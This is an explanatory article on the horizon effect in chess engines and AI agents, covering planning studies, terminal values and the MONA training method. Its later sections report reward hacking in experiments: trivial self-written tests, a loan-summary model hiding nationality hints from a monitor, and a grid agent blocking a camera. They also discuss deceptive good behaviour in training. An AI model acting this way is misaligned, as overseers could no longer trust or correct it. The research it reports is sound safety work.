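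Such an estimate can capture advantages that emerge only beyond the search depth. Klein describes AlphaZero giving up pieces for long-term positional gains that ordinary engines could not find. He contrasts this with a 2008 game in which the engine Rybka was ahead in material in a blocked position, avoided a draw against Hikaru Nakamura, and lost. Its evaluation counted the extra material but misjudged the pawn structure that made it useless.

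A learned score is still an estimate based on patterns from other positions. It is least reliable when the result depends on one exact, unusual sequence of moves, so the program has to search those positions.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Maharaj and colleagues tested both designs on a position of this kind, which Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material and has to give up a knight on the way to checkmate. The original has a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, though White still wins. Placing one black knight on a different square fixes the flaw and gives White a forced mate in 15 moves.

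On the original, Stockfish 14 reached depth 30 after 77 seconds and scored White as losing by 2.84 pawns. The winning first move was not among its top five. By depth 39, after 18 minutes, it had found the move and scored White as winning by 3.99. On the repaired version, it found the mate after 24 minutes, at a reported depth of 37 ply, although the mate takes only about 30. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to the engine's rules for saving time. The move that gives up the knight probably comes late in the engine's list, so it searches what follows less deeply.

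Leela examined 60 million positions in the repaired version without finding the mate. This was about 34 times its fair share of computing power relative to Stockfish, by the standard of a leading engine tournament. Its network gave the winning first move a 7.4% chance of being best and a capture on e3 a 15.8% chance. The search then spent 92.5% of its positions on the capture, because the correct line shows no benefit until the whole mate is visible.

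This is a missed win rather than a case of the negative horizon effect, because neither engine was trying to postpone a loss. The test also used only one puzzle, composed to be hard to solve, and engines from 2021. But it shows a clear difference between the two methods. Once the researchers had played the first move, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

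## Does the comparison hold for AI agents with short horizons?

The horizon effect can occur without an opponent. Its three conditions are that an agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, judges the end of each plan by an estimate that leaves out a coming loss, and can delay that loss in a way that leaves it worse off. Many agents outside games use *receding-horizon planning*, in which they plan a fixed number of steps, take the first one and plan again from the new state. Chess programs also start a new search after every move, so both kinds of agent can repeat the error.

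Suppose a software agent pays a firm's bills, and a bill for 100 is due today. The firm can't avoid the bill, but the supplier will extend the deadline by one day for a fee of 10, up to five times. Each day, the agent adds up its payments over three days, counting that day, and ignores any debt that remains afterward. Paying now costs 100. Three extensions cost 30 and move the bill to the fourth day, so the agent buys an extension. It does the same on the next two days. By then only two extensions remain, too few to move the bill past the three days it counts, so the agent pays the 100, which brings the firm's total to 130.

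If the agent plans five days ahead, it wastes only one fee, and if it plans six days ahead, it pays at once. It also pays at once if it plans three days ahead but subtracts any debt left at the end, because the three extensions then appear to cost 130.

### Other reasons to pay for delay

An agent that *discounts* later results, giving them less weight the further off they are, can buy the same extensions even when it plans far enough ahead to foresee the bill. If each day's payments count for 80% of the previous day's, the agent counts a bill of 100 as 80 when it is delayed by a day. Adding the fee of 10 makes 90, which is still less than paying 100 now. The agent therefore buys all five extensions, even if it plans further ahead, and the firm spends 150.

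The agent's objective may also stop at a set time. If it covers payments up to Friday, and the agent can postpone a bill for 100 to Saturday for a fee of less than 100, then postponing it is correct by that objective, even though the agent may know the bill will arrive.

An agent with no lookahead compares only the immediate results of its actions. It would also buy all five extensions, since 10 is less than 100, so in this example it is the extreme case of a short horizon. But most mistakes caused by a lack of lookahead don't involve delaying a loss. The agent takes an action that looks good but leads to a bad outcome, because it never checked what would follow.

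Long tasks can also fail because errors accumulate, even if the agent planned them correctly. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't repair a mistake will complete only about 37% of tasks that take 100 steps.

To diagnose a horizon error, an experimenter therefore needs to show that the agent makes sacrifices to delay a loss, and that it stops making them when the experimenter extends its lookahead past the loss or corrects its estimate of what follows the plan, while keeping the agent's objective the same. The sacrifices alone are not enough evidence, because delay is sometimes worth the sacrifice. A supplier might cancel the bill, or an opponent might blunder. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expects a learning agent that starts by losing every game to draw out its losses for as long as possible, and he counts lasting 20 to 40 moves against a chess master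 as an achievement.

### Traps in a graph search

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents that looked different distances ahead on the same task. The agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links people, places and other things. Each agent started at something mentioned in the question and chose one link at a time until it reached an answer. The part of the graph it could see always contained a path to the right answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. The main model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

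They compared four ways of choosing a link:

- *Greedy choice* takes the link with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial paths with the best total scores so far.
- *Lookahead* follows each link for two steps and adds up the scores.
- *FLARE*, the researchers' own method, uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate paths of up to three steps. A language model scores whole paths, and the agent takes one step before planning again.

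The researchers also labeled some first steps *myopic traps*. A trap had one of the best immediate scores but made the answer unreachable, or much further away, even though another available step still led to it.

| Measure | Greedy choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
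| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Looking two steps ahead more than halved the rate of traps. Beam search raised the rate, because it considers more paths but still ranks them by the scores that make traps attractive. Even so, it answered more questions correctly than greedy choice. On one question set, LLaMA 3.1 8B got 46.9% right with greedy choice, 51.3% with beam search, 52.7% with lookahead and 58.1% with FLARE. FLARE changes the scoring and the search as well as the depth, so its lead over simple lookahead can't be attributed to a third step alone.

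In a further test, the researchers chose the first step for the agent. All the strategies they compared did equally well after a correct first step, and all failed after a trap. This supports their view that early commitment causes most of the damage, although the failures follow partly from the definition of a trap, since some traps make the answer impossible to reach.

The experiment meets half of the diagnostic, because longer lookahead reduces the error. But falling into a trap differs from making a delaying move, because the agent hasn't foreseen a loss and sacrifices nothing to postpone one. To test for the horizon effect, the researchers would need to add an unavoidable penalty and a detour that delays it but leaves the agent worse off, then vary the lookahead.

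An appendix to the paper covers agents whose lookahead is too short. If an agent counts the next *k* rewards in a task of *H* steps, and no single reward is larger than *R*, there are tasks in which it falls short of the best possible total by at least

*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The proof builds a task from stretches of *k* + 1 steps, each with a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for the first *k* steps, and then only the good one gives *R*. The agent can't tell the paths apart by looking ahead, so a misleading immediate score leads it to choose the decoy. In a 13-step task, an agent that looks two steps ahead can miss four rewards this way, and one that looks five steps ahead can miss two. These are missed gains, like the mate that Leela failed to find in Plaskett's puzzle, and again the agent gives up nothing to delay a loss.

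Wang and colleagues also tested agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, this time with GPT-4o-mini. A tree search that followed its whole plan without revising it completed 73.5% of the tasks, while FLARE, which replanned after every step, completed 77.8%. Replanning lets an agent use what it has just observed. It doesn't help the bill-paying agent, because each new plan also leaves out the remaining debt.

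### Long tasks and short lookahead

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), "horizon" means the number of steps a task requires, not how far the agent looks ahead. The researchers built a benchmark called HORIZON, which lengthens tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and compared GPT-5-mini with Claude-4-Sonnet in all four. Success dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length. This happened after very little lengthening for website tasks, and after more for operating system and database tasks.

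The researchers attributed 72.5% of the failures to problems in carrying out the task, such as bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and earlier mistakes that later steps built on. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. In one example, an agent leaves deleted records in an early database table, which inflates the results of every later analysis that uses it. In another, a user forbids any change to the payments data, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there. Looking further ahead would not correct the table or remind the agent of the instruction.

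A language model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate. On 40 failed runs, its labels agreed well with one human expert's, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts agreed less with each other, scoring 0.61. None of the seven categories separates giving something up to delay an inevitable loss from other mistakes. A horizon error would probably count as a planning error, so the study can't show how common horizon errors are.

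Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the success rates are a poor guide to current frontier agents. The diagnostic doesn't depend on the model, but it requires control over how far the agent looks ahead. That is easier with an explicit planner like FLARE than with a language model that plans in its written reasoning.

### Valuing what comes after the plan

A receding-horizon planner can correct for its cut-off by adding a *terminal value*, an estimate of everything that will follow the plan. For a plan of *n* steps, it then maximises

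*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ₋₁ + *V*(*s*ₙ)

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *V*(*s*ₙ) is the estimated value of the state in which the plan ends. Terminal values do the same job as quiescence search in chess, but they estimate what follows the cut-off instead of searching it.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact, and a longer plan can make up for a worse estimate. In the bill example, three extensions cost 30, so a three-day planner pays at once if it estimates the remaining debt at more than 70. A five-day planner pays at once if its estimate is above 50.

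An agent needs to look only one step ahead if it has a perfect estimate of the next state's value. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof that an agent acts optimally if it maximises its immediate reward plus the value of the next state under the best possible play. Nobody has a perfect estimate of that value for most real tasks, just as no chess program has a perfect static evaluation.

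Removing the cut-off and counting all future rewards equally can fail, as Hutter shows in a discussion of what he calls the horizon problem. His agent can earn *l* days of holiday by first working √*l* days in a row. Each day of holiday is worth 1 point and each day of work is worth nothing. If the agent has a known lifetime of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100, which earns 100 points. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would earn only about 73.

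After 10 days of work, the agent could take 100 days off, but one more day of work would earn it 121. Without an end date, the same comparison favours work on every later day, so the agent never takes its holiday. Here the agent postpones a gain instead of a loss, and it does so because it has no horizon.

Discounting would make it stop, but the discount factor sets its own time scale, which is about 100 days for a factor of 0.99 a day. Hutter also considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and compared it to how people of age *k* seldom plan more than *k* years ahead. He was unsure whether the choice of horizon was a minor detail or a central problem for planning in general.

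### Short horizons as a safeguard

Some AI safety researchers want to shorten the horizon on purpose. In *reinforcement learning*, developers train a system by rewarding its actions. Ordinary methods also strengthen actions that bring reward several steps later. The system may therefore learn to take an early action only because it makes a later reward easy to get in a way the developers didn't intend. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking.

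Their method, MONA, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action on

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action actually leads to. Rewards from later steps have no effect on how the system learns to act now.

In a test-driven development experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's score was based on the share of these tests it passed, and it counted ten times as much as the tests' score.

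Ordinary reinforcement learning used the code score to train the test-writing step as well, and the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the same rewards, MONA had a lower measured reward but produced better code. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence of how much MONA would help in normal use.

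A second experiment shows more clearly what MONA gives up. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that used only the finances could average 0.4, which is about what MONA scored. Ordinary training scored higher because the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice the hints. They returned under MONA when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed model finish the task.

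In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole, but could get more reward by first blocking a camera with another box. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between MONA and ordinary training in this environment.

When a chess program loses a rook beyond its search horizon, the loss still counts in the game. MONA, by design, leaves later rewards out of the training objective and relies on the overseer's approval, which works like a terminal value. The overseer could therefore introduce the same error. If the overseer approved every extension of the bill and forgot about the debt, MONA would train an agent to keep buying extensions.

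Training an agent over a few more steps usually makes it more capable and gives it more room for reward hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues show that this isn't always true. In one small example, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91.

The researchers also expect MONA to reduce performance. An agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder, because an overseer would not have approved it. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that just returned the answers needed to pass its tests. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and see it as preparation for more capable ones.

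### When a short-sighted agent looks ahead anyway

MONA removes a training incentive, but the trained system may still reason about the distant future. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, gives the example of a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. The essay treats refusal as a warning sign, because a deceptive system would also give up reward now for more later, for instance by behaving well in training to get deployed.

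A short-sighted agent might refuse to press the button for several reasons. It may assume that its earlier self reasoned the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points, compared with 0 if both refuse. Uncertainty about the time can also lead it to refuse. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the time, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step, expects to lose points overall by pressing.

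The agent's goal also matters. An agent with the goal "Do not press the button" is short-sighted, because its goal concerns only the present, but it still refuses to press the button. Any sequence of actions fits some short-term goal, so short-sightedness alone can't guarantee that an agent is safe. One worrying case is an agent whose goal is to do well in training, though according to the essay this is unlikely to arise in practice.

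These are thought experiments, and how well they apply to real agents depends on how training shapes the agents' reasoning. A commenter on the essay argued that common reinforcement learning methods reward agents for not cooperating with copies of themselves, if training includes such situations. That would weaken the argument from similar reasoning. The commenter still worried about agents that are unsure of their own situation, because training might do little or nothing to shape what they believe about it.
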